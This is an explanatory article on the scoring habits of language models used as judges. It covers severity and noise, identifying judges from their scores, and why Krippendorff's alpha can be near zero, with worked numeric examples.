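# Evaluative fingerprints: the scoring tendencies of language models used as judges

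## What is a scoring tendency, and how does it differ from random error?

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, most often text by another language model. Developers use judges when a task has no answer key, as with summaries or advice, and when paying people to read thousands of outputs would cost too much. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses: measuring how well a model performs, giving a model feedback to learn from, and labelling or generating data. The same kind of grade can therefore determine which model ranks first and influence what the next model learns to write.

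A scoring tendency is a habit that persists when a judge scores the same material again. For example, one judge gives low marks to nearly everything, another rewards length, and another seldom uses the top of the scale. Nasser (2026), in *Evaluative Fingerprints*, calls the whole set of persistent habits that distinguishes one judge from another the judge's evaluative fingerprint. Random error is the part of a score that varies when the judge scores the same material again. A single score combines the quality of the text, the judge's tendencies and random error, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

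### What a judge does

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a kettle that broke 40 days after purchase. The shop takes returns for 30 days, and a two-year guarantee covers faults. The judge receives the question, the shop's rules, the chatbot's answer and a rubric, meaning the written criteria and scale that the judge has to apply:

> Rate the answer from 1 to 10 for how well it resolves the customer's question. 9–10: correct and complete. 6–8: correct but incomplete. 3–5: partly wrong. 1–2: wrong or off topic. Return the score and a one-sentence reason.

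The chatbot's two-sentence answer explains that the return period is over but the guarantee covers the repair, and it links to the claim form. Using the same rubric, one judge gives the answer a 6, commenting that it is accurate but thin. Another gives it a 3, citing missing detail, and another gives it a 10.

In practice, even the rubric often varies. Chehbouni and colleagues compared the instructions that different research teams gave their judges for rating the fluency of news summaries on the same benchmark. The scales ranged from 1–3 to 1–100, and one team didn't define fluency at all. The human annotators behind the benchmark had used a five-point scale and looked at five summaries side by side. Two published fluency scores can therefore differ because of the instructions, apart from any scoring tendency of the judges.

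The kettle example uses pointwise scoring, in which the judge scores each output on its own. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The format affects which habits can show. A judge that takes three points off everything takes them off both answers, so its harshness doesn't affect a pairwise verdict, but a preference for long answers still does. Pairwise comparison also allows a habit that pointwise scoring cannot have, which is preferring whichever answer the prompt presents first (or second).

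A developer can use one judge or a panel, in which several judges assess the same items and the developer averages their scores or counts their votes. Developers use panels hoping that the judges' habits will cancel out, but whether they do depends on the kind of habit.

### The score model

A simple model splits each score into five parts:

**score = overall mean + item quality + judge severity + judge-by-item interaction + run-to-run noise**

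In symbols, for item *i*, judge *j* and run *r*:

$$X_{ijr} = \mu + q_i + s_j + w_{ij} + e_{ijr}$$

Item quality is how far an item lies above or below the average item. Severity is how far a judge's scores fall, on average, below a stated reference, so a severity of 3 enters the sum as −3. Leniency is the opposite. The judge-by-item interaction is the part of a judge's difference from other judges that varies by item and recurs when the judge scores again. Noise is whatever changes between runs. It arises because a language model normally draws its output at random from weighted possibilities, so the same prompt can yield a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next.

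The table below gives invented scores for four answers to the kettle question. Each judge scored each answer twice. The gold label, here a careful human expert's score, is the standard for measuring a judge's accuracy.

| Answer | Gold label | Harsh judge | Length-favouring judge | Noisy judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Short, correct, complete | 9 | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 10, 8 |
| 2. Long, correct, small gap | 7 | 4, 4 | 10, 10 | 5, 9 |
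| 3. Medium, correct, larger gap | 6 | 3, 3 | 6, 6 | 8, 4 |
| 4. Long, partly wrong | 4 | 1, 1 | 7, 7 | 3, 5 |
| Average | 6.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

With the gold labels as the reference, the overall mean is 6.5, and answer 1 is 2.5 points better than average. The harsh judge's score for answer 1 is 6.5 + 2.5 − 3 + 0 + 0 = 6. The −3 is the same in every row, so this judge ranks the four answers correctly but scores them all too low.

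The length-favouring judge has zero severity, since its average equals the gold average. Its score for answer 1 is 6.5 + 2.5 + 0 − 6 + 0 = 3. The −6 is the interaction term, which is +3, 0 and +3 in the other rows. The judge looks perfectly calibrated if you compare only averages, but it scores answer 4, which is partly wrong, four points higher than answer 1, which is correct.

For the noisy judge, the first score of answer 1 is 6.5 + 2.5 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 10. In the second run the last term is −1, so the score is 8. The deviations were +1, −2, +2 and −1 in the first run, and the same numbers with opposite signs in the second, so they average to zero. Real noise rarely cancels exactly after two runs, but its average shrinks toward zero as runs accumulate.

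With only one run, the noisy judge can't be distinguished from one with stable but unusual priorities. Deviations of +1, −2, +2 and −1 could come from either. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point for a larger version of the statistical model, which also has terms for the system under test: with one run per cell, the data cannot separate the highest-order interaction from noise. The study therefore runs every judgment three times. An evaluation that runs each judge once per item can describe how judges differ on average, but it cannot establish which item-level disagreements reflect stable tendencies.

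Severity also depends on the reference used. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) measures leniency as the judge's total minus the gold total, on 210 short answers that the researchers constructed so that they knew which required elements each one contained. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, have no such key and measure each judge from the mean of their panel. In the kettle table, the three judges' overall average is 5.5, so by this measure the harsh judge has a severity of only 2, and the other two now look lenient by 1 point each. As Zhu and colleagues note, this method can't detect a bias that every judge shares, because the bias shifts the panel mean too. If all three judges had scored three points lower, these figures would be the same.

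Changing the reference does not change the distance between judges. The harsh judge is 3 points below the other two with either reference. Sunkavalli (2026) checked this in *LLM Judges as Raters*, using real data from twelve judges of school essays. When the reference changed from human scores to the centre of the panel, the judges' order and the gap between the harshest and the most lenient stayed the same.

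A panel's average score partly reflects each judge's scoring tendency. Averaged over both runs, the three judges give answers 1 to 4 scores of 6, 7, 5 and 4. Answer 2 ranks above answer 1 because one judge penalizes short answers enough to outweigh the other two judges, who order the answers correctly.

### Why more data removes noise and leaves tendencies

Averaging more runs reduces random error but not bias. As Sunkavalli puts it, "replication sharpens a biased estimate." If a harsh judge tends to give a 6 to an answer that deserves a 9, averaging a thousand runs would produce a very precise 6.

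Extra items help more, but they don't reduce the effect of a judge's severity. Zhu and colleagues measured this on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-turn questions scored from 1 to 10, where five models were both scored and used as judges. For scores given to the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) was 1.53 between questions and 0.95 between judges. The residual variance, which combines noise and interactions, was 1.49. Averaging over 80 questions divides the question and residual variances by 80, to about 0.02 each. The variance between judges stays at 0.95 because each judge applies the same offset to every question. With one judge and one answer per question, the choice of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the benchmark score for each of the five models.

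Interaction lies in between. Over many varied items, a judge's pluses and minuses tend to cancel in the average, so Zhu and colleagues can leave interaction in the residual. But they cancel only if the items are a fair mixture. If one chatbot always writes long answers, the judge that favours length will keep raising that chatbot's score, and adding more items won't average the advantage out. *Ask Which, Not How Good* models this case with a separate term for each pairing of judge and system.

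In Sunkavalli's study, the twelve judges each scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school examination three times. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 56.7% of the total variance, and differences between topics for 3.5%. Severity accounted for 16.7%, the interaction of judge and essay for 14.3%, and the interaction of judge and topic for 1.0%. Together, these three persistent differences between judges accounted for about four times as much variance as run-to-run noise, which made up 7.8%. The exact shares depend on the selection of essays, which Sunkavalli chose to spread across the range of human scores. A different selection would probably give the essays a larger share and severity a smaller one. The noise share is, if anything, high for these judges, because much of it came from running them at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how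 random a model's output is, and 0 is the least random setting.

### Self-consistency, agreement and accuracy

People often call a judge "reliable" without specifying which of three properties they have in mind.

Self-consistency is how closely a judge repeats its own scores on the same items. In the kettle table, the harsh judge and the length-favouring judge repeat their scores exactly, while the noisy judge's scores differ by 3 points on average between its two runs.

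Inter-judge agreement is how closely the scores of two or more judges match on the same items. The harsh judge and the length-favouring judge differ by 4.5 points on average, the widest gap of any pair in the table, although they are the only two that always score consistently. Researchers usually report agreement as a coefficient that corrects for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement.

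Accuracy is how closely a judge's scores match the gold labels. Both self-consistent judges miss by 3 points on average. The noisy judge misses by 1.5 in a single run, and the average of its two runs matches the gold labels exactly, so the judge that looks worst on a repeat test is the most accurate of the three. The harsh judge's scores still correlate perfectly with the gold labels, because correlation ignores a constant offset, while the length-favouring judge's correlation is −0.44. A developer can therefore use the harsh judge to rank answers, but not to decide whether an answer is good enough.

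The same separation appears in real judges. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small open models scored each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its scores exactly in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, but LLaMA's scores correlated less well with human ratings and were further from them. This shows that a repeat test cannot replace a comparison with human ratings, though two models are too few to suggest that steadier judges are generally worse.

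Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a starker case in pairwise comparison. They presented each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge with no position preference would pick each position half the time. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 on a measure of repeatability where 1 is perfect, but their choices departed from an even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless for comparing answers.

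A judge can be consistent with itself and still disagree with other judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges matched their own earlier verdicts 86% of the time at a temperature of 1, and matched one another's 76% of the time. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) explains why a repeat test does not reveal this disagreement. Within one model and one prompt, the interaction recurs in every run, so it counts as signal in the test. In Kishore's simulated ratings, repeated runs of a single set-up agreed almost perfectly, with alphas of .91 to .94, but the largest source of error was that the three simulated models ranked the responses differently.

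Judges can also agree without being accurate. A second copy of the length-favouring judge would match the first on every answer, and both would prefer the wrong long answer to the right short one. Different models can share errors too. Gold labels are also uncertain, since most of them record human judgments. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that research teams have collected these judgments with vague instructions and inconsistent definitions. Accuracy here means closeness to a chosen standard, which may itself be poor.

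### Where the tools come from

Most of these tools predate language models. Researchers in educational measurement have studied for decades how examiners differ when they mark the same essays, and they developed two main methods for doing so. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, replaces the single error term of classical test theory with separate variances for raters, tasks and occasions. Many-facet Rasch measurement estimates each rater's severity on the same scale as the quality of the work. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied generalizability theory to human and machine scoring of a Chinese language examination. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used the Rasch method to compare nine language models with human raters of hate speech. Sunkavalli combined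 both methods and could collect more than 100,000 scoring events, more than any panel of human examiners could deliver, by having every judge mark every essay several times.

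## Can a judge be recognised from its scores alone?

If a judge's habits persist, its scores should be enough to identify it. Nasser tested this with nine judges. Each judge scored 120 items three times, for 3,240 evaluations in all, where an item is a combination of a video and what the study calls a "pack". Nasser then used a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to identify the judge behind an evaluation from its rubric scores alone. It picked the right judge 77.1% of the time, compared with 11.1% for random guessing.

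The same judges barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.042, where 0 is the level expected by chance, and it was negative for two of the qualities that judges scored under the rubric. The judges don't agree on what is good, but each differs from the others consistently enough to be identified by those differences. Nasser calls this the "reliability paradox".

When Nasser added features describing the judges' behaviour, accuracy rose from about 77% to 89.9%. Accuracy was highest, at 99.6%, in distinguishing two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, so models from the same developer evidently needn't score alike.

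Much of the gap between the 99.6% and the 77.1% arises because choosing between two judges is easier than choosing among nine. Guessing between two is right half the time, and a nine-way classifier has to rule out eight wrong judges instead of one. If it could separate the right judge from any single rival 97% of the time, and the eight comparisons were independent, it would get all eight right with a probability of 0.97⁸, or about 78%. By this rough estimate, the two GPT models are only a little easier to separate than an average pair.

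### How such a classifier works

Each evaluation becomes a row of scores, one for each dimension of the rubric, labelled with the judge's name. The researcher sets some rows aside for testing and trains a classifier on the rest. The classifier then predicts the labels of the test rows from the scores alone, and its accuracy is the share it gets right.

Many algorithms can do this. One of the simplest computes each judge's average row in the training data and assigns a new row to the judge whose average is nearest. Suppose the rubric for the kettle answers asks for three sub-scores, and three new judges have these (invented) averages:

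| Judge | Correctness | Completeness | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 6 |

A new evaluation has the scores 6, 5 and 5. To measure its distance from each judge, the algorithm squares the three differences and adds them up. That gives 1 for judge A, 13 for judge B and 11 for judge C, so the algorithm picks A.

Now suppose judge A gives an excellent answer 8, 8 and 8. The distances are 27, 9 and 5, and the algorithm wrongly picks C. A harsh judge's scores for an excellent answer can look like a lenient judge's scores for an ordinary one, so differences in quality between items make judges harder to recognise.

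One remedy is to subtract each row's average before comparing. The new row becomes 0, 0, 0, which matches judge A exactly, while B's profile becomes +1, −2, +1 and C's becomes 0, +1, −1. This removes the overall level of the scores and keeps only their pattern across dimensions. A more powerful classifier can use both the level and the pattern, along with details such as a judge never giving a 10.

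The example also makes Nasser's paradox less puzzling. In the score model, recognition is easy when the judges' own terms (severity and interaction) are large compared with noise and differences in item quality. Agreement is high when differences in item quality are large compared with everything else. If nine judges with strong scoring tendencies score items of similar quality, they should be easy to recognise and should agree little, so the two findings are partly the same.

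### Nasser's measures of a judge's disposition

Nasser calls the outlook behind a judge's scores its "evaluative disposition" and describes it along several axes. One is harshness or leniency, which is severity in the score model. Another is emphasis on dimensions, meaning which qualities a judge treats more strictly or weighs more heavily, as judge B does with completeness.

Within-judge stability is self-consistency, which the study measures with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). For one judge scoring the same items repeatedly, the usual form is

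$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}$$

The numerator of the ICC is the variance between items in that judge's scores, and the denominator is that variance plus the variance between runs of the same item. In the earlier kettle table, the harsh judge and the length-favouring judge both have an ICC of 1, while the noisy judge's is about 0.27. Since the ICC is a ratio, the same amount of noise produces a lower value when the items are closer in quality.

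The remaining measures concern the evidence a judge cites. "Receipt validity" appears to mean whether that evidence is really there. Semantic linkage is how well the evidence supports the judge's claim. Nasser assesses it with natural language inference (NLI), a standard technique for deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The "shotgun index" presumably measures a judge's tendency to cite many things on the chance that some are relevant.

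A judge's citations aren't part of its scores. To the extent that the 89.9% figure relies on them, it measures how recognisable the whole evaluation is, and the figure for scores alone remains 77.1%. A judge's average harshness or ICC would also be an unfair feature if the researcher computed it from all of that judge's evaluations and attached it to each row, because the repeated value would identify the judge.

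### Does being recognisable mean having a theory of quality?

Nasser concludes from these results that each judge "implements a distinct, stable theory of quality", which shapes how it interprets any rubric. But a judge could be recognisable from its scores without having such a theory.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) gave different models the same prompts and trained a classifier to recognise which model had written each text. The classifier was highly accurate, and shuffling the words of each text barely reduced its accuracy. Shuffling destroys the argument and most of the meaning, so vocabulary was enough to identify the model. A judge might likewise be recognisable from superficial patterns in its scores.

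The simplest such signal is severity. Suppose two judges rank everything identically but one scores lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best rule attributes any average above the midpoint to the more lenient judge, and its accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{g\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Here *g* is the gap between the judges' averages, σ is the standard deviation of a judge's scores, *n* is the number of scores, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The variances that Zhu and colleagues measured for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B imply a typical gap of about 1.4 points between two judges and a σ of about 1.7. Using severity alone, one would then identify the right judge about 65% of the time from one score and about 94% from 16 scores on different questions.

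A classifier using a single score could reach 99.6% accuracy only if the gap were 5.3 standard deviations, which is implausibly large for most rubrics. But Nasser's classifier had scores on several dimensions. If one of the GPT models is harsher on all of them, and the dimensions vary somewhat independently, a much smaller gap on each would be enough.

Some judges differ mainly in how high they score overall. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models graded the same projects and differed considerably in generosity, but the marks of six of them correlated at 0.78 to 0.99. You could recognise several of these graders by their averages, although they would rank the projects in much the same order. The study also shows how easily general generosity can be mistaken for favouring one's own work. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its own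 final submissions 37 percentage points above the average of the other six graders, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored its own 23 points above, but the models that were generous to themselves tended to be generous to every writer.

In other settings, differences in severity leave much of the disagreement unexplained. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, had three judges from different developers score 200 samples on several metrics. Agreement was poor on some metrics, with an alpha as low as 0.42. Rank correlations were nearly identical to the alphas, so the judges also disagreed about which samples were better. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), which studied assessments of merchants' business risk, found model-specific patterns. Its measure of bias ranged from −0.33 to +0.77 points, and the patterns persisted whether or not the judges knew which model had written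 an assessment.

Subtracting each row's average, as in the example above, and retraining the classifier would test Nasser's conclusion directly. If accuracy stayed near 77%, severity couldn't be the main signal. If it fell close to 11%, there would be little evidence of different priorities. Nasser's abstract lists emphasis on dimensions among the ways the judges differ, but the accuracy it reports doesn't separate emphasis from severity. Testing the claim about "any rubric" would also require training a classifier on scores from one rubric and testing it on scores from another.

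### The risk from repeated runs

The split between training and test data also matters. Nasser's judges scored each item three times, and a self-consistent judge will often produce the same or nearly the same row of scores each time. If one run of an item is in the training data and another is in the test data, the classifier can match the two rows without learning anything general about the judge.

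Suppose nine judges gave each item random scores and repeated them exactly in every run. They would have no severity, priorities or standard of quality. A classifier trained on one run could still match most rows from the other runs to the right judge, provided that the rubric had enough dimensions to make each row distinctive. On new items, its accuracy would drop to chance, about 11%.

A careless split would normally produce this overlap. If a researcher assigned 80% of the evaluations to training at random, about 96% of the test evaluations would have at least one other run of the same item by the same judge in the training data. Keeping all 27 evaluations of an item (nine judges, three runs) on the same side of the split prevents this. If several items share a video, keeping all of those items on one side is safer still.

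Nasser's abstract does not specify which kind of split produced the 77.1%. If runs of the same item were in both the training and test sets, the figure overstates how well the classifier would recognise a judge on new material. It would still be evidence of self-consistency, but weaker evidence of a general disposition.

### Better evidence for different priorities

Since a judge's severity doesn't affect its pairwise verdicts, pairwise comparison tests its priorities more cleanly. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this format in *JudgeProfile* to examine why judges disagree. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources and had 21 judges choose the better response in each pair. Separately, the judges compared the two responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail, with the responses shown in both orders.

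The researchers then fitted a simple model that predicts a judge's overall choice from its attribute comparisons:

$$\Pr(\text{judge } j \text{ prefers A}) \approx \sigma(b_j + \mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)$$

The list **d** records which response has more of each attribute, the weights **w** set how much each attribute counts for that judge, and *b* is a constant. The function σ (not the standard deviation here) turns the total into a probability. Two judges can disagree because they compare the attributes differently or because they weigh them differently.

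Judges that chose different winners mostly weighed the attributes differently. After the researchers excluded two judges with severe position bias, pairs that disagreed on the winner still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home workout plans was better, because they disagreed about whether specificity or insight mattered more. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer on insight found the first more insightful.

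Each judge's weights were also stable. When Cao and colleagues estimated them from separate halves of the data, the two sets matched closely, with reliabilities of 0.911 to 0.986. Between different judges, the average correlation was only 0.609. It was 0.575 when every judge's weights came from the same set of attribute comparisons, so the differences in weighting don't depend on differences in those comparisons. For example, Google's Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions above correctness, while its Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness.

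This supports Nasser's idea much better than recognition does, though only in a more modest form. A correlation of 0.609 means the judges' priorities overlap a good deal. The model predicts about 82% of their choices, but its weights describe what a judge does and don't show how it arrives at a choice. When the judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, and a disagreement about facts is more likely to come from error than from different priorities.

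### Telling models from people

Researchers have also tried to detect whether a person or a language model produced a set of scores. This matters in peer review, for example, where a reviewer could submit a model's scores and write "N/A" in the comment box, leaving no text to examine. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) built J-Detector for such cases and tested it on human scores from four datasets and scores from 20 language models.

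J-Detector combines the scores with measurements of the judged text, including its length, vocabulary, readability and sentence structure. It also uses ratings of that text by a small language model, Qwen3-8B. A classifier converts all this into a number that is positive if a model probably produced the judgment and negative if a person probably did. The detector then adds up these numbers over a group of judgments from the same source.

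The text measurements matter most when there is only one score. A 4 out of 5 is almost no evidence of who gave it, but a 4 for a long, polished and empty answer is stronger evidence. On HelpSteer3, where each judgment is a single comparison of two responses, a standard text classifier using only the scores reached an F1 of 50.9%, and J-Detector reached 74.0%. (F1 combines the share of flagged judgments that came from models with the share of model judgments that the detector flagged.) On HelpSteer2, which has five scores per response, the same classifier reached 98.1%.

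More judgments help because each one adds a little evidence. If one judgment puts the odds that its author is a model rather than a human at 3 to 2, sixteen independent judgments with equally strong evidence for a model would raise them to more than 600 to 1. The gain is smaller in practice because some judgments often favour a model author while others favour a human one. On HelpSteer3, F1 rose from 63.9% with one judgment to 85.0% with sixteen.

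Scoring on more dimensions makes a judge easier to recognise for a similar reason, and it also reveals patterns that a single score can't, such as a habit of rating clarity above soundness. When Li and colleagues used only one of the five scores in a set of reviews for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, F1 fell from 97.2% to 72.3%. A coarser scale also loses information. Merging the seven levels of HelpSteer3 into three reduced F1 from 72.9% to 57.7%.

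The researchers summarise these effects in an index of detectability:

$$\mathrm{Det} = 1 - \exp(-\beta\, m\, d \log S\, \Delta^2)$$

It rises with the number of judgments *m*, the number of dimensions *d*, the number of scale levels *S* and the distance Δ between the human and model score distributions. The constant β depends on the data. Doubling the number of judgments has the same effect as doubling the number of dimensions. Treating the two as equal overstates what extra dimensions add, because a judge's sub-scores often rise and fall together (the halo effect), and five sub-scores that move together carry less information than five separate judgments.

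The same reasoning applies to Nasser's nine judges, but telling models apart relies on different signals from detecting model-made scores. Any habit that models share and people lack helps with detection, but only differences between models help tell them apart. A model could therefore be hard to distinguish from a person but easy to distinguish from another model. Li and colleagues found that larger models were generally harder to detect than smaller ones from the same family, as were models that rank higher on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers. These harder-to-detect models may still score differently from one another.

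Differences between models can make them harder to detect. When Li and colleagues mixed scores from several models in both the training and the test data, F1 on HelpSteer2 fell from 99.8% to as low as 66.9%, because the detector had to learn several patterns at once. On the NeurIPS reviews the drop was relatively small, which the researchers attribute to biases the models share when reviewing papers.

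## What does an agreement coefficient near zero mean?

Nasser's nine judges had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.042. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so a value near zero means only that the two are about equal. The judges may have had different ideas of what is good, but alpha can also be near zero for judges that rank the answers in the same order or give the same verdict 99% of the time.

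### How alpha works

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines the coefficient as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement, D_o, is the average distance between different judges' scores for the same item. The expected disagreement, D_e, is the average distance between two scores drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. If the judges always match, D_o is 0 and alpha is 1. If scores for the same item are, on average, as far apart as scores drawn from the whole pool, D_o/D_e is 1 and alpha is 0.

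For numerical scores, the usual distance is the squared difference, so a gap of 1 point counts as 1 and a gap of 3 points counts as 9. Suppose judge A gives five items the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and judge B gives the same items 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The gap is 3 on every item, so D_o is 9. The ten scores form 45 possible pairs, whose squared differences add up to 425, so D_e is 425/45, or 9.44. Then

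$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{9}{9.44} \approx 0.05$$

The correlation between the two judges is 1. They agree completely about which items are better, and their alpha is almost zero.

Nominal distance is for labels with no order, such as "safe" and "unsafe". It is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers sort ten items into two categories and agree on six of them, so D_o is 0.4. Of their 20 labels, 14 are in one category and 6 in the other, so two labels drawn at random differ 44% of the time. Alpha is only 0.095 because the observers' 60% agreement is only slightly higher than the 56% expected by chance.

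Ordinal distance is for ranks. It depends on how many of the scores lie between two values, so a gap across a crowded part of the scale counts for more. The choice of distance can change alpha considerably. For another set of ratings, by four observers, Krippendorff calculates an alpha of 0.743 with nominal distance, 0.815 with ordinal distance and 0.849 with squared differences.

Many studies report kappa instead, which uses agreement in place of disagreement:

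$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P_o is the share of cases in which two judges give the same label, and P_e is the share expected by chance. Cohen's kappa is for two judges, and Fleiss's kappa is for any number. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes both as related to alpha and notes that Fleiss's kappa is almost the same as alpha with nominal distance. A kappa near zero can therefore be misread in the same ways.

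### The customary thresholds

Researchers customarily rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800 and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.800. *MÖVE*, the benchmark for German public administration, rounds these limits to 0.80 for "good" reliability and 0.67 for "acceptable" reliability.

Both numbers are conventions and don't follow from the formula. Depending on the scale, a coefficient of 0.65 could be called good, substantial or inadequate. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale on which an intraclass correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 is "good", but it also follows the custom that an alpha below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) uses another scale and describes a kappa of 0.664 as "substantial" agreement.

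The level of agreement needed depends on how the scores are used. Weak agreement on single answers may do little harm if a developer averages thousands of scores to compare two chatbots. But when a single score determines whether a chatbot's medical advice reaches a patient, even a coefficient of 0.80 may be too low.

### Why alpha can fall below zero

The score model (quality, severity, interaction and noise) makes it easier to see what moves alpha. Two judges' scores for the same item differ because of severity, interaction and noise. Two scores from anywhere in the pool usually differ for these reasons and also because the items differ in quality. However, with *m* judges, about one random pair in *m* comes from a single judge, and severity adds nothing to the gap between those two scores. For many items, this gives

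$$\alpha \approx \frac{\sigma^2_q - \sigma^2_s/m}{\sigma^2_q + (1 - 1/m)\,\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_r}$$

Here σ²_q is the variance of item quality, σ²_s is the variance of the judges' severities, and σ²_r is the residual variance, which combines interaction and noise.

The same expression describes the simplest intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for several judges, so alpha with squared differences is practically the same number as that ICC. Other versions of the ICC handle severity differently. The "absolute agreement" version, σ²_q / (σ²_q + σ²_s + σ²_r), counts severity as error but can fall below zero only through sampling error. The "consistency" version, σ²_q / (σ²_q + σ²_r), leaves severity out. Subtracting each judge's average from its scores before calculating alpha gives the consistency version.

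In Sunkavalli's study of twelve essay judges, a fairly ordinary case, the variance shares imply an alpha of about 0.60 if we count differences between essays and between topics as quality. Subtracting each judge's average from its scores would raise alpha to about 0.72.

The numerator is negative whenever the variance of item quality is less than σ²_s/*m*. In the extreme case, the items have no shared variance at all and each judge gives every item the same score. Let V be the variance of those fixed scores across the judges. The average squared difference between two judges on the same item is then 2V. Two scores drawn from the pool come from the same judge about one time in *m*, in which case they don't differ, so the expected disagreement is about 2V(*m* − 1)/*m*. Dividing one by the other gives

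$$\alpha \to 1 - \frac{m}{m-1} = -\frac{1}{m-1}$$

For nine judges, the limit is −0.125, which is also the lowest possible value with a large set of items.

Krippendorff attributes values below zero to sampling error or "systematic disagreement". Systematic disagreement can be a fixed difference in severity, though people easily take it to mean that the judges hold opposed views. If one judge gives five items a 3 each and another gives all of them a 6, their alpha is −0.8, the lowest possible for two judges and five items. Two judges that score the items 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 also have an alpha of −0.8. Within each pair, all five items have the same average score, and alpha can't distinguish judges that each score every item the same from judges that rank the items in opposite orders.

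Having nine judges makes it no easier to tell reversed rankings from fixed offsets. If four of them ranked the items in one order and five in exactly the reverse order, alpha would be about −0.11, slightly higher than the −0.125 that fixed offsets can produce.

### Four causes of a value near zero

Each row of this table shows a different way for two judges to get an alpha near zero. The scores are invented.

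| Cause | Judge A | Judge B | Alpha | Rank correlation | Alpha after subtracting each judge's average | Identical scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different severity | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Items of similar quality | 7, 8, 7, 6, 7 | 8, 7, 6, 7, 7 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 20% |
| One dominant category | 19 passes, 1 fail | 19 passes, 1 fail (a different answer) | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 90% |
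| Different rankings | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 5, 3, 1, 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 20% |

Alpha is nearly the same in every row. The other columns make it fairly easy to identify differences in the judges' severity or a dominant category, but their values are the same whether the items are similar in quality or the judges rank them differently. Telling those two cases apart requires information about the items.

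### Different severity

Rank correlation compares only the order in which two judges put the items. If it is high and alpha is low, the judges mostly agree about which items are better but use the scale differently. Subtracting each judge's average from its scores and recalculating alpha shows how much of the disagreement comes from differences in severity. The judges have to score the same items for this to work, since otherwise a judge's average could be low because its items were worse.

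If alpha is still well below the rank correlation after the subtraction, the judges may be using different amounts of the scale. This usually lowers alpha less than a difference in severity does. Two judges that give 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 have an alpha of 0.82, although the second uses only half the range of the first.

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) contains a real case in which two of its judges differed mostly in severity. DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash scored the same 595 outputs, and their scores correlated at 0.895. DeepSeek's scores were 0.122 lower on average, while the standard deviation of the difference was only 0.090. If both judges' scores were equally spread, these figures imply an alpha of about 0.73, which would rise to about 0.90 without the offset. The study cites the high correlations as support for its evaluation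 method. That is reasonable if only the ranking matters, but comparing one judge's scores directly with the other's would be misleading.

A difference in severity must be very large to bring alpha to zero by itself. For two judges that rank every item identically, the gap between their average scores must be about twice the standard deviation of item quality. The 3-point gap in the table is enough only because the items differ so little in quality.

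### Items of similar quality

In the table's row for similar items, the judges never differ by more than one point. All five items deserve a 7, so the scores vary only because of the judges' small errors. If the same judges made the same errors on items that deserved 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, their scores would be 1, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 2, 3, 4, 7, 9, and alpha would be 0.95. The observed disagreement is 0.8 in both cases, but the expected disagreement rises from 0.89 to 15.1. Psychometricians call this effect range restriction.

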